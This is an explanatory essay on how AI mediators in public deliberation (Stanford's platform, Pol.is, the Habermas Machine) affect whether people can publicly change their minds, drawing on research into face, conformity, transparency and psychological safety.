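# Designing AI-mediated deliberation so that people can change their minds without losing face

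## What does an AI mediator do in a group discussion?

An AI mediator is an AI system that acts as a go-between in a group discussion, for example by summarising participants' views or drafting a statement for them to accept, reject or amend. Governments, universities and companies already hold public discussions on software that does some of this work. Their main reason is usually that it lets more people take part for less money. Using it also changes what it is like to admit in front of others that someone else had the better argument.

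Suppose a town is thinking of closing its library to save money. At a meeting, a resident argues for closure because few people borrow books any more and the building is expensive to heat. Another resident answers that the library has the only free computers in town, and that people without one at home use them to apply for jobs and benefits. The first resident had not thought of that, and she finds it a good reason to keep the library open. She can say so in front of neighbours who heard her argue the opposite ten minutes earlier, keep quiet and vote against closure later, or go on defending closure because she has already started.

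### Deliberation and its organised forms

The second resident offered her some deliberation, meaning discussion in which people weigh reasons for and against a proposal before judging it. A town meeting may not contain much deliberation. Several organised formats are designed to make it more likely, and they put the resident in rather different positions.

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose a broadly representative group by lottery, and the members learn about a question, discuss it with the help of facilitators and write recommendations together. DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, a handbook for organisers, includes the search for common ground in its definition of an assembly. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, recommends at least four full days of in-person meetings in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*. Public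 authorities in 28 of its member countries ran 716 assemblies, citizens' juries and similar processes between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 randomly selected citizens, according to its *Citizen participation and deliberation*. Because an assembly ends in a common text, the resident must eventually support or oppose a recommendation on the library.

Participants in a deliberative poll are not asked to agree on a common text. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised the method in 1988, and Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy, in *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Organisers survey a random sample, send its members balanced briefing material and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, agree on questions and put them to competing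 experts and politicians, then answer the original survey again. Under their guidelines, moderators must not voice opinions, seek consensus or take votes by show of hands. The resident would record her new view in a questionnaire that the other participants do not see.

Opinions do move in deliberative polls, and not always in one direction. In a 2007 poll in Sofia on policy towards the Roma, the share who agreed that Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43 to 21 percent, while the share who agreed that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease rose from 60 to 69 percent. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared two large online deliberative polls with control groups who only filled in the two surveys, and found that the control groups' answers also drew closer together. Some of the change in raw before-and-after figures like Sofia's may therefore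 come from answering the same question twice rather than from discussion.

Online platforms are the third and loosest form. Participants may speak over video at a fixed hour or type whenever they like, in a room of ten or a crowd of thousands. Organisers save on travel, venues and catering, but the developers of Stanford's own platform concede that they have found no online equivalent of the coffee break, where people who have just disagreed get to know each other. The coffee break might have been the easiest place for the resident to tell one neighbour that he had a point.

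All these forms run into what Fishkin calls a trilemma. Democratic institutions aim at inclusion (as many people as possible take part), political equality (each voice counts the same) and deliberation (people think the matter through), but he argues that an institution that secures two of these will usually lose the third. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives a familiar example for each pair. A national vote includes everyone and counts each ballot once, but one vote among millions gives each voter little reason to study the question. An open online forum lets anyone argue at length, but people who are organised or have more free time end up dominating it. A deliberative poll gives a random sample equal voice and time to think, but leaves out everyone who was not selected.

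In 2004 Fishkin and Bruce Ackerman proposed a Deliberation Day, on which citizens everywhere would discuss the issues in small groups shortly before an election. Such a day would need an enormous number of moderators. In Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020), Alice Siu, the associate director of Fishkin's centre, said the reason for automating the job was that nobody could train thousands of people to do it.

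The trilemma explains why much of this software exists, but it has little to do with the resident's problem. Her problem could count as one of deliberation, since weighing reasons is not much use if acting on them is too embarrassing. Yet a process can be large, equal and well informed and still leave her having to retract her opinion in front of an audience.

### The roles that software plays

An AI mediator's simplest job is to manage turns. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform is a video call with no chairperson, built for deliberative polls and used by more than 30,000 people between 2018 and the end of 2025. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how it runs a room. In the three events that Goyal and colleagues studied, a room typically held 5 to 12 people; the developers think 8 to 15 works best. The platform mutes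 everyone by default. A participant who wants to talk presses a button and joins a queue that the whole room can see. When her turn comes, the platform opens her microphone, enlarges her picture and starts a 45-second countdown. Anyone may interrupt for 15 seconds, which pauses the speaker's clock. In practice, people mostly interrupt to report a sound problem or ask for an urgent clarification.

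If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the platform prompts the whole room. If one person has said nothing for a while (typically three minutes), it prompts only that person, on their own screen, sometimes with the argument that the room has discussed least. A human chair could hardly do that without drawing attention to the person. Any participant can propose moving to the next topic. The platform then polls the room privately, and the discussion moves on if more than half of those who respond, and at least two people, agree. Without that agreement, the discussion still moves on once it has used 120 percent of the time set aside for the topic.

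The software is mostly a timer and a list. It uses machine learning to transcribe speech, track which arguments the group has covered and flag possibly abusive remarks. The developers have been cautious about letting it act. In the 2020 version, the software cut a speaker off for a few minutes if most listeners confirmed that a remark was offensive. The current version still polls the listeners, but a human supervisor sees the result and decides what to do.

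This kind of automation does not seem to stop people from changing their views. Gelauff and colleagues report a Finnish experiment in which Kimmo Grönlund and colleagues randomly assigned participants to an in-person meeting with a human moderator, an ordinary video call with a human moderator, or the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three, so there is no sign that the platform makes it easier for people to change their minds than an ordinary meeting does.

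The platform's queue would give the resident a minute or two between hearing the point about the computers and having to respond to it, and nobody could talk over her when she did. In the last 15 minutes, when participants submit questions for the expert panel, she could ask where people would apply for benefits if the library closed, which would show doubt more gently than a retraction. But the main difficulty would remain. The anonymous polls cover only procedure, so to tell the room that she has changed her mind about the library, she would still have to ask for the microphone and say it on camera.

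Pol.is, an open-source system also written Polis, maps participants' opinions. An organiser posts a topic and some opening statements, and participants see one statement at a time, in a partly random order, and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they cannot reply to anyone else's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who include the system's makers, write in *Polis* that they left out reply threads because threads let individuals drag a conversation off topic.

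The software then turns the votes into a map. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Where a participant never saw a statement, it fills in that statement's average. A standard statistical technique, principal components analysis, finds the two directions along which participants differ most and places each person on a flat map. A clustering algorithm sorts the points into between two and five groups. For every group and statement the software estimates how likely a member is to agree:

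P = (1 + number in the group who agreed) / (2 + number in the group who voted)

The added 1 and 2 keep the estimate near one half until votes come in. To find common ground, Pol.is multiplies the values of P across all the groups, which can rank statements differently from a simple count. Suppose 1,000 townspeople vote on the library and fall into a group of 900 and a group of 100. One statement wins 95 percent of the large group and 10 percent of the small one, or 86.5 percent of everybody. Another wins 70 percent of each group. A simple count favours the first statement, but the product is about 0.10 for the first and 0.49 for the second, so Pol.is ranks the second far higher.

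The best-known use was a 2015 consultation in Taiwan on whether and how to regulate Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part, and the 1,238 who had voted often enough to be counted split into a camp for Uber and a camp against it. Both camps put safety first and agreed that drivers should carry liability insurance. Some of the wider agreement depended on phrasing. The anti-Uber group rejected the statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but did not dispute that taxi service could improve.

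It is harder to say how much such a map reflects the public and how much it reflects the software. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), by one of the Stanford platform's developers, examines 119 Pol.is conversations with at least 100 voters each. The algorithm always reports at least two groups, even if everyone agrees. When Gelauff recomputed the groups from the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42 of 112 conversations. The formula that picks the next statement also favours popular ones. After ten votes, a statement that everyone liked carries 121 times the weight of one that everyone disliked, other things being equal. Participants therefore see a larger share of popular statements than people wrote, which could make a crowd look more harmonious than it is. A bug switched this weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026.

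The resident could use Pol.is without losing face, because she would only tap a button on a card and no one could reply. But she might not see the good reason, or stop to think about it. The median participant in Gelauff's data cast 28 votes in about four minutes, and only about 8.5 percent are known to have returned. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes Pol.is as a "minimally reflective process", which seems fair. Organisers can make up for this by using the map to prepare a discussion. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how participants in Taiwan's vTaiwan programme deliberated on the five statements that had most divided the online voters and recorded how their opinions shifted.

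A third kind of software writes group statements, which express what the members can jointly endorse. The main example is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts a statement from members' written opinions and revises it after their criticisms. The resident can criticise a draft that ignores the computers and endorse the next one without announcing that she has changed her mind.

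AI can also help people reflect in private. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has launched a platform in Washington, D.C., where the city government wants to know what residents think about technology. According to The Stanford Daily's *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC*, users first consider the topic alone, then answer an AI agent that prompts them to reflect. They also see how other users' opinions are distributed. On such a platform, the resident could raise her doubts about closure with the AI agent before any neighbour heard of them.

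In its most ambitious role, the AI represents a person by arguing or voting in their place. Tessler and colleagues cite research by Jarrett and colleagues (2023) on language models that stand in for individuals in group decisions. A representative would let the resident skip the meeting. But if it had learned her views before that evening, it would keep arguing for closure, because she was the one who needed to hear about the computers.

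### Two questions about any such system

Does the design make it socially easier for people to change their minds, and are the resulting changes real? The second question depends on whether people have revised their beliefs or only agreed outwardly. Belief revision is a change in what a person privately thinks, made for reasons they accept, that lasts beyond the discussion. Outward agreement is assent that a person expresses, aloud or by ticking a box, without a matching change in private belief.

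Changing one's mind and agreeing publicly can happen separately. If the resident is persuaded but goes home without saying so, her neighbours still think she supports closure. If she endorses a compromise because it is late and everyone else has, the group has her agreement without her view having changed. Software can even record agreement that nobody gave. Pol.is counts people as agreeing with the statements they submit, without asking them. Gelauff used people's other votes to predict whether they agreed with their own statements, and for 18.5 percent of the statements that allowed a prediction, disagreement looked more likely. The method is rough, and some of those people surely meant what they wrote, but others may have submitted a view only to see how people would vote on it.

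The two questions can also conflict, because a button that makes it painless for the resident to endorse a new position makes it equally painless to endorse one she does not hold. Group totals will not distinguish these cases. Goyal and colleagues point out that opinions can converge because everyone moves the same proportion of the way towards the average, as conformity would predict, or because some sceptics become supporters and some supporters become sceptics, and that the final spread can be identical in both cases.

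## Why does changing one's mind in public cost face?

If the resident tells the meeting "I was wrong about that", she risks losing some face. The sociologist Erving Goffman brought this idea into social science from Chinese usage in *On Face-Work* (1955). He wrote that in any encounter a person takes a "line", a pattern of words and gestures that shows how she sees the situation and the people in it, including herself. Face is the good standing she can claim because of the line others think she has taken. By arguing for closure, the resident presented herself as someone who had looked at the library's figures and was prepared to be unsentimental about them. Her neighbours have treated her as that person for ten minutes, and a retraction would end that treatment.

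Goffman located face in how the people present interpret an encounter, rather than inside the person. A platform can therefore affect face, because its design determines much of what they see. Amy Edmondson drew on Goffman in her 1999 work on psychological safety to explain why speaking up can damage a person's image.

In *Politeness* (1987), the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson divided face into the want for others' approval (positive face) and the want to act without interference (negative face). A face-threatening act runs against one of these wants. An order threatens the hearer's negative face, and a criticism threatens the hearer's positive face. Other acts threaten the speaker's own face, such as apologising, confessing and contradicting oneself. Someone who says "I was wrong about that" is doing a little of all three. They are also doing a favour to the neighbour who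 mentioned the computers, by acknowledging in front of everyone that he had a point.

Brown and Levinson estimated the weight of a threat with a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious their culture considers the act. As W rises, people go from saying the thing outright to softening it, then to hinting at it, and finally to keeping quiet. The resident's question to the expert panel would be a hint. But the formula covers only one speaker and one hearer, while the resident has a room full of hearers, including strangers and friends who agreed with her.

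She could lose standing with them in three ways. She may look incompetent, because she argued for closing a building without finding out what people used it for. She may look inconsistent, because she said the opposite ten minutes ago and might change her mind again. And she may look disloyal, if other people in the room wanted closure and thought she was on their side. A remedy for one of these may not help with the others. Better briefing material would make her less likely to look incompetent, but it would not make her look less disloyal to her allies.

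### Holding people to an answer

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) measured how firmly people stick to an answer they have already given. It used a task that Solomon Asch had devised, in which the members of a small group look at a line and say which of three other lines has the same length. Only one member is a real participant. The others work for the experimenter, and although the answer is easy to see, they all give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 lines.

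Deutsch and Gerard put 101 students through two rounds of this, one with the lines in view and one about three seconds after the experimenter had removed them. Each student therefore faced a unanimous wrong majority 24 times. The researchers counted how often the student made the same mistake as the majority, and varied the conditions:

- Some students sat beside the three accomplices and gave their answers aloud. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, and saw what they took to be the other people's answers as lights on a panel.
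- Some students wrote down their own answer before they learned anyone else's. They used an erasable pad that they wiped after each line, an unsigned sheet that they threw away afterwards, or a signed sheet that they knew they would hand to the experimenter. The signed sheet was a public commitment, meaning that the student had stated a position where others could hold him or her to it.
- Some students behind partitions wrote nothing down but learned that they belonged to one of twenty groups, and that every member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of Broadway tickets.

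| Condition | Mean errors out of 24, face to face | Mean errors out of 24, behind partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing written | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Erasable pad | – | 3.90 |
| Unsigned sheet | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Signed sheet | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| Nothing written, group prize | – | 12.47 |

Students who sat face to face with the others and wrote nothing down went along with the wrong majority about 30 percent of the time. Writing down and signing their answers cut that to about 10 percent. The partitions alone made much less difference, but they were a poor test of anonymity because many students did not realise that the others could not tell whose answer was whose. Deutsch and Gerard thought clearer anonymity would have had a larger effect.

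The signature seems not to have mattered, since students with an unsigned sheet held out at least as well as those who signed. Deutsch and Gerard guessed that anything in ink felt public because somebody might see it. The erasable pad helped less, but it still helped, which suggests that people also feel some obligation to stick to an answer that only they know about.

Students offered the prize made twice as many errors as students behind the same partitions with no prize, although each error reduced their group's chance of winning. Seven of the 15 said without being asked that they felt an obligation to the others. A platform that tells strangers they are a team with a joint statement to write could create a similar obligation, even if its only purpose is to learn their honest opinions.

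Deutsch and Gerard explained their results with a distinction that psychologists still use. Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, as when a student thinks "they'll laugh at me." Informational influence is accepting what others say as evidence about the world, as when a student thinks "three people can't all have misread it."

The BCcampus textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* describes private acceptance, a real change of opinion, as the usual result of informational influence. Normative influence is more likely to produce merely outward agreement. Private acceptance only loosely matches belief revision, though, because a student who trusts three strangers' eyesight over her own has changed her mind but has no reason of her own for the new answer.

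Deutsch and Gerard also considered influence from a machine. Someone judging which of two lines is longer may well change her answer if a measuring or computing machine she believes infallible contradicts her. They thought this could hardly count as normative influence, which comes from other people's expectations. An AI mediator is a less clear case. The resident faces no disapproving looks when it offers her an argument in private, but a draft it presents as the group's view also conveys her neighbours' expectations.

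The experiment makes commitment look like a virtue because the majority was wrong every time it disagreed with the student. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that unless groups encourage independent judgement, consensus is "likely to be an empty achievement". They did not test a student who had written down a wrong answer and then heard the right one from everybody else, but reluctance to contradict a written answer should work the same way whoever is right. The resident who opens the evening by arguing for closure has done something close to signing the sheet. That commitment will help her resist if the room tries to bully her, but it will also make it harder for her to change her mind when somebody mentions the computers. Researchers in Geneva have since tested what happens when organisers ask participants in a real deliberation to state their positions at the outset.

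### What observers think of people who change their minds

Face depends on what other people think of a person. Whether they think less of someone who backs down varies with what that person was wrong about and who is watching.

The evidence on admitting factual errors is fairly encouraging. In *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015) asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had tried and failed to reproduce a finding, either their own or someone else's. In some versions the original researcher then conceded online that the effect was probably not real, and in others the researcher stood by it. The scientists rated the damage to the researcher's reputation on 15 items, each scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more damage.

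Scientists who imagined their own finding failing expected an average rating of 2.87, while those who judged somebody else gave an average of 2.24. This difference in viewpoint accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.23), a large effect. Conceding had a smaller effect. Scientists who judged somebody else gave researchers who conceded an average of 2.09 and those who refused 2.38 (a partial eta squared of 0.06). Scientists who imagined themselves in that position expected conceding to make almost no difference (2.85 against 2.90).

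Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the reputational harm of a failed replication. However, one group of scientists predicted what "other scientists" would think, while another reported what they themselves would think. Part of the gap between the two groups' answers may arise because people describe themselves as more generous than their colleagues. The sample also came largely from Twitter and professional mailing lists, and nobody in it was facing a real failure. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites studies suggesting that researchers' fears about failed replications may be well founded.

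In experiments from the 1970s, Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that onlookers to a brief argument thought less of a person who admitted being wrong, while the winner of the argument thought more of that person. Fetterman and Sassenberg discount this somewhat because the people in those experiments gave in very easily. If the result holds, the resident mainly risks losing face with the rest of the room, and the neighbour who persuaded her would be the safest person to tell.

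Politicians seem to gain from admitting mistakes too. Henderson, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *The Reputational Impact of Wrongness Admission by a Politician*, gave 736 people in four studies an invented story in which a politician either admitted or refused to admit an error. In three of the studies the politician was Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Participants rated politicians who admitted the error as warmer and more competent, and were more willing to support them. Neither the politician's party nor the participant's ideology made a significant difference.

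People lose more face when they give up a moral position than a practical one. Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt published 15 studies on this in 2017, with nearly 6,000 participants. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes one in which almost 800 people read about a member of the US Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some versions gave a practical reason for the position, such as the cost of changing government systems, and others a moral one, such as justice. Participants rated the politician before and after learning that he or she had switched sides.

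Participants rated politicians who changed their minds as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support if their original position had been moral rather than practical. They did not consider these politicians any braver. Even participants who agreed with the new position saw them as hypocritical, though slightly less so. The effect was modest and was not significant in some of the 15 studies, but it held when the data were pooled. In one study, the leader had changed position after a transformative experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row. Participants still thought the leader was hypocritical, but also more courageous.

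These results are compatible with those of Henderson and colleagues, who compared politicians who admitted an error with politicians who refused to. Kreps and her colleagues compared people who had all changed their minds, to see whether those who had begun with a moral claim fared worse. Someone can lose standing by abandoning a principle and still do better than if she had clung to a factual mistake. If the resident had argued for closure because of the heating bill, she could probably change her mind without losing much face. She would lose more if she had called the library an injustice to taxpayers.

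The philosopher Kyle Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that such studies leave out details people normally use to tell a genuine change of mind from pandering. The reasons for the change are probably among the most useful of these details. *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?*, from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, recommends describing the compelling arguments one came across, because they make the reversal less surprising, and it then looks less hypocritical. The resident has a good argument that makes her change of mind respectable, but her neighbours would not see it if a platform showed them only that her vote had changed.

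People can lose face for seeming disloyal before they have changed their minds. Hussein and Wheeler studied this in *Is Open-Mindedness a Liability in Today's Polarized Politics?* (2024), with seven main and nine supplementary studies and more than 9,000 respondents by the count in Mendelson (2024). Their American participants read about John, an invented member of their own party. Twitter had recommended that he follow the account of someone in the other party. John either followed it, saying that he wanted to engage with that perspective, or blocked it. Participants liked John much better when he blocked it, as Stafford recounts in *The costs of being open-minded*.

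*In a Polarized World, an Open Mind Can Hurt Your Reputation* (Gelfand, 2024) reports that in one study, 55 to 60 percent of participants thought the owner of an account was immoral and disliked a man named John for listening to him. Participants who did not think the owner immoral did not dislike John for listening. They also approved of listening when the same views came from someone in their own party or someone whose party they did not know. In a further experiment, John's reputation benefited when he followed an untypical member of the other party.

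Stafford finds the effect credible but notes that it rests on what people recruited online say about a fictional man, and they might treat a friend differently. Still, the result about unknown sources is encouraging for AI mediators. A system that passes on an argument without revealing its author's party might let people take it seriously at less risk to their reputation among their own side, though Hussein and Wheeler did not test such a system.

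If Fetterman and Sassenberg are right, people seem to overestimate how much admitting a factual error will hurt their reputation. We have no similar reason to think they overestimate the damage from abandoning a moral position or listening to political opponents, because the studies by Kreps and by Hussein and their colleagues measured what observers thought without comparing it with what the person being judged had feared. Some people who keep quiet on a divisive subject may be judging their audience correctly.

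### The audience outside the room

A recording or published transcript adds people who were not at the meeting to the audience. Some of them may learn of the retraction without learning of the argument that led to it.

The convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 met behind closed doors. In April 1830 James Madison, one of its leading members, told the historian Jared Sparks, who recorded the conversation in his *Journal*, that opinions were varied and crude at the start and that members kept changing their minds. Madison said that if they had committed themselves publicly at first, they would have thought consistency required them to hold their ground. In secret, each could drop an opinion once he stopped believing it, and was "open to the force of argument". Madison doubted that a public convention would have adopted any constitution at all.

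This is almost exactly the effect Deutsch and Gerard found, and Madison described it 125 years earlier, having seen it himself. But the account is second-hand, it concerns events 43 years in the past, and Madison had good reason to be proud of them. Participants' memories could also be wrong. In the same journal, Madison tells Sparks that Alexander Hamilton had badly misremembered his own plan for the presidency.

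Better evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates at the US Federal Reserve. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were erased afterward. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members expected the same for future meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said when they expected their words to stay private with what they said when they expected publication.

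Before the change, members disagreed more often than their votes showed. The economist Ellen Meade, in *The FOMC*, found that they officially dissented 7.5 percent of the time but disagreed in the room about 30 percent of the time when they discussed short-term rates. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) compared meetings from 1989 to 1997, in which the chairman, Alan Greenspan, would propose a rate, the members would respond, and the committee would vote. After 1993, members were less likely to object aloud to his proposal, even allowing for the state of the economy. Their votes, which had always been public, did not change.

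Members also became less likely to object in discussion and then vote in favour. Such a switch might mean that the discussion had persuaded a member, or that he was supporting the group after making his point, and the vote does not show which. Members at the Fed seem to have avoided saying things they might later have to take back, whereas Madison worried that members would stick to what they had said in public.

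Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, analyzed the transcripts by computer and also found a benefit. When discussing interest rates after 1993, members used 30 percent more words but made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions. They were giving longer speeches and conversing less. Some of this could reflect the economy, or the Fed's new practice of lightly editing the transcripts. So they also compared newer with longer-serving members in the same meetings, reasoning that people still building a reputation have more to fear from publicity.

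The newer members reacted more strongly to publicity. Compared with colleagues who had 20 more years at the Fed, they cut their questions in the interest-rate discussion by an additional 52 percent of the old average and became more likely to go along with Greenspan. But in the earlier part of the meeting, when members present their views of the economy, they cited more figures and raised a wider range of topics. Other members, particularly Greenspan, also took up their topics more afterwards. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publicity made people prepare better, and that this mattered at least as much as the conformity.

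The evidence for conformity is weaker than the evidence for preparation. In the same comparison using Meade and Stasavage's measure of spoken dissent, newer members dissented less, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, a test that falsely dated the reform to 1990 found almost no effects, which makes it less likely that the results reflect a trend already under way.

Defenders of publicity would have predicted the better preparation. John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), thought that even voters should usually vote in the open. He regarded the vote as a trust that people exercise on behalf of the public, and believed that people who must defend their conduct to others will make sure they have solid grounds for it. The political theorist Jon Elster compared the Philadelphia convention with the French assembly of 1789, which debated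 in public. Speakers with an audience find it awkward to argue from plain self-interest, so they appeal to the common good, sometimes insincerely, and may then feel bound to act on what they said. Elster called this the civilising force of hypocrisy. He also thought that an audience encourages passion and makes it harder to back down.

People feel bound by what they have said in public, which makes Elster's hypocrites behave better but would have made Madison's delegates behave worse. Feeling bound is good if what they said was right, but what people say at the start of a discussion is often wrong. This is a reason to make prepared statements and final decisions public and keep the discussion in between private. Before 1993 the Fed did something similar, publishing its members' votes by name and a short account of the discussion that did not attribute remarks to anyone.

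The case for holding people to every remark is also weaker for the resident than for a central banker. She holds no office, so she owes her neighbours less of an explanation when she changes her mind, though she still has to live next door to them.

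## Does psychological safety make people readier to revise their views?

Psychological safety is a group's shared belief that nobody will punish or humiliate a member for speaking up, asking a question or admitting an error. If the resident's neighbours shared that belief, she could tell them she had changed her mind about the library without expecting them to bring it up for years. There is good evidence that people in safe groups talk more openly, but the main studies did not measure whether they revise their beliefs, so it is unclear whether she would also change her mind more readily.

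### Safety in work teams

The idea of psychological safety comes from research on organisational change. In 1965 Edgar Schein and Warren Bennis argued that people need to feel secure before they can change. Amy Edmondson later found large differences between teams in the same organisation. In her hospital study, nurses in some teams discussed medication errors openly, while nurses in others kept quiet about them. One nurse said that people who made mistakes got "put on trial".

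Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, then studied a manufacturer of office furniture with about 5,000 employees. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams, who worked in areas such as sales, production and product development. They rated seven statements about their team on a scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Three of the statements were:

- "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." (Agreement lowers the score.)
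- "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues."
- "It is safe to take a risk on this team."

Teammates tended to give similar answers. Team membership accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in scores, so psychological safety seems to be a property of the group as well as of individual temperament.

Teams that felt safer reported more of what Edmondson called learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback, discussing errors and testing assumptions. The correlation across teams was 0.80 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). That figure could be inflated, because contented people may rate everything about their team highly. But managers outside each team, who received its work, also rated its learning behaviour, and their ratings still had a correlation of 0.60 with the team's own sense of safety. The safer teams also performed better, apparently because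 they learned more.

For example, one production team stained furniture parts, and when workers at the next stage pointed out drips, the stainers thanked them and fixed the part. Under an earlier leader, they had looked for faults in the work of whoever complained. One member said people now admitted their mistakes, where they used to claim not to remember.

The resident would have to do something close to this. The large difference is that nobody can show her a fault in her opinion about the library the way they could point to a drip, and she may reasonably go on thinking there isn't one.

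Edmondson surveyed each team only once, so she could not show that safety caused the learning. She thought safety and learning probably influenced each other, because members who take a risk and go unpunished will feel safer next time.

### What goes with safety

*Psychological Safety* (Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues, 2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. It corrected the correlations for unreliable measurement, which makes them somewhat larger than the raw ones.

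| Outcome | Correlation with safety, individuals | Correlation with safety, groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learning behaviour | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Satisfaction | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Information sharing | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Task performance | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Voice (suggesting improvements) | 0.31 | – |
| Creativity | 0.13 | 0.29 |

The correlation between psychological safety and speaking up is 0.31, which is lower than one might expect given how researchers define safety. Differences in safety account for about a tenth of the differences in how much people speak up.

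Some of the other figures are probably too high. Among individuals, the correlation between psychological safety and task performance was 0.54 in published studies and 0.19 in unpublished ones. It was 0.40 when someone rated performance and 0.07 when performance was measured objectively. The correlation with learning behaviour seems more reliable. Among groups, it did not differ significantly when different people rated psychological safety and learning behaviour.

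Frazier and colleagues did not examine whether people changed their private beliefs. Of the outcomes they did examine, learning behaviour comes closest, since one of Edmondson's statements is that the team often seeks new information that leads it to make important changes. But a team can change its procedures while some members still think the old ones were better.

Teams also get a lower learning score on Edmondson's questionnaire if they handle differences of opinion privately instead of discussing them as a group. Many AI mediators are built to let people disagree in private, so a town that used one might hold a good meeting and still score badly on her scale.

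### From speaking up to changing one's mind

The case for expecting safety to produce belief revision can be set out as five claims:

1. An organiser or a platform can make participants feel safe with one another.
2. People who feel safe say what they think, even when it is awkward.
3. The rest of the group therefore hears reasons it would otherwise have missed.
4. People who feel safe weigh those reasons more openly, because they have less to defend.
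5. If the reasons are good, people change their minds and say so.

It is unclear how far anyone can create safety among people who have just met. The people in Edmondson's study had worked in their teams for 2.4 years on average, and even the newest team was four months old. She argued that beliefs about how others will react depend on a shared history and cannot form meaningfully in a laboratory. But how long members had worked in a team made no significant difference once she controlled for its leadership and resources, so a long history may not be necessary. Strangers on a video call may also need less safety, because they will probably never meet again. The resident needs more, because she will see her neighbours at the shops.

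The claims about speaking are better supported. Edmondson cites research by Stasser and Titus (1987), who found that groups mostly discuss what all their members already know. The correlations of safety with voice and information sharing suggest that it helps members share what only some of them know. Safety may therefore matter more for the resident's neighbour than for her. Perhaps he applies for benefits on the library's computers, and so knows that people use them for this. If he is too embarrassed to mention it, she won't hear the argument that would have persuaded her.

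There is less evidence that people who feel safe weigh reasons more openly. Edmondson cites work on "threat rigidity", the tendency of people and organisations under threat to think and act less flexibly. Removing the threat should remove this rigidity, but it does not give anyone a reason to reconsider, and a person who feels entirely at ease might see no need to.

Even if all of this works, people who feel safe may not change their stated views more often, because safety also makes it easier to say "I've listened to everyone and I still think we should close it." Deutsch and Gerard's students would presumably have gone along with the wrong majority less often if they had felt safe. We should therefore expect people who feel safe to admit more real changes of mind and make fewer false ones. An organiser who only counts changes of position might find fewer in a safe meeting than in an intimidating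 one, and conclude that the safe meeting had failed.

Organisers can also mistake comfort for safety. Edmondson described safety as confidence that the team will not embarrass, reject or punish someone for speaking up, and she distinguished it from permissiveness and constant good cheer. She also distinguished it from cohesion, because members of a close-knit group may avoid disagreeing with one another. If the neighbour keeps quiet about the computers because he doesn't want to embarrass the resident, the evening will be pleasant and she won't lose face, but she won't change her mind either. By Edmondson's definition the room is not very safe, because he could not bring up a difficult issue.

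### Helping opponents feel understood

An early experiment with a language model tested something close to the claim that people become more open when they have less to defend. In October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 people to discuss United States gun laws in online text chats (*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, 2023). They paired people who wanted stricter laws with people who thought the laws were about right or too strict.

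In some of the pairs, one person had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, a model now several generations old. The assistant offered three rewordings before that person sent their first message of more than four words, and again at every other turn after that. One restated the partner's point to show that the writer had understood it, another acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and the third made the message more polite. The writer could send one of these, edit it or send the original. Writers accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions.

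People who received the reworded messages rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats, on questions such as whether they felt heard and understood. Their willingness to respect people who disagreed with them about guns was 2.5 points higher, and about 6 points higher in chats that ran to the full four prompts. The people with the assistant did not rate the conversation any better, but they too became more willing to respect their opponents.

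Opinions on gun laws shifted slightly across all the conversations, and no more in those with the assistant. When Argyle and colleagues contacted the participants again nearly three months later, they found no sign that the other effects had lasted.

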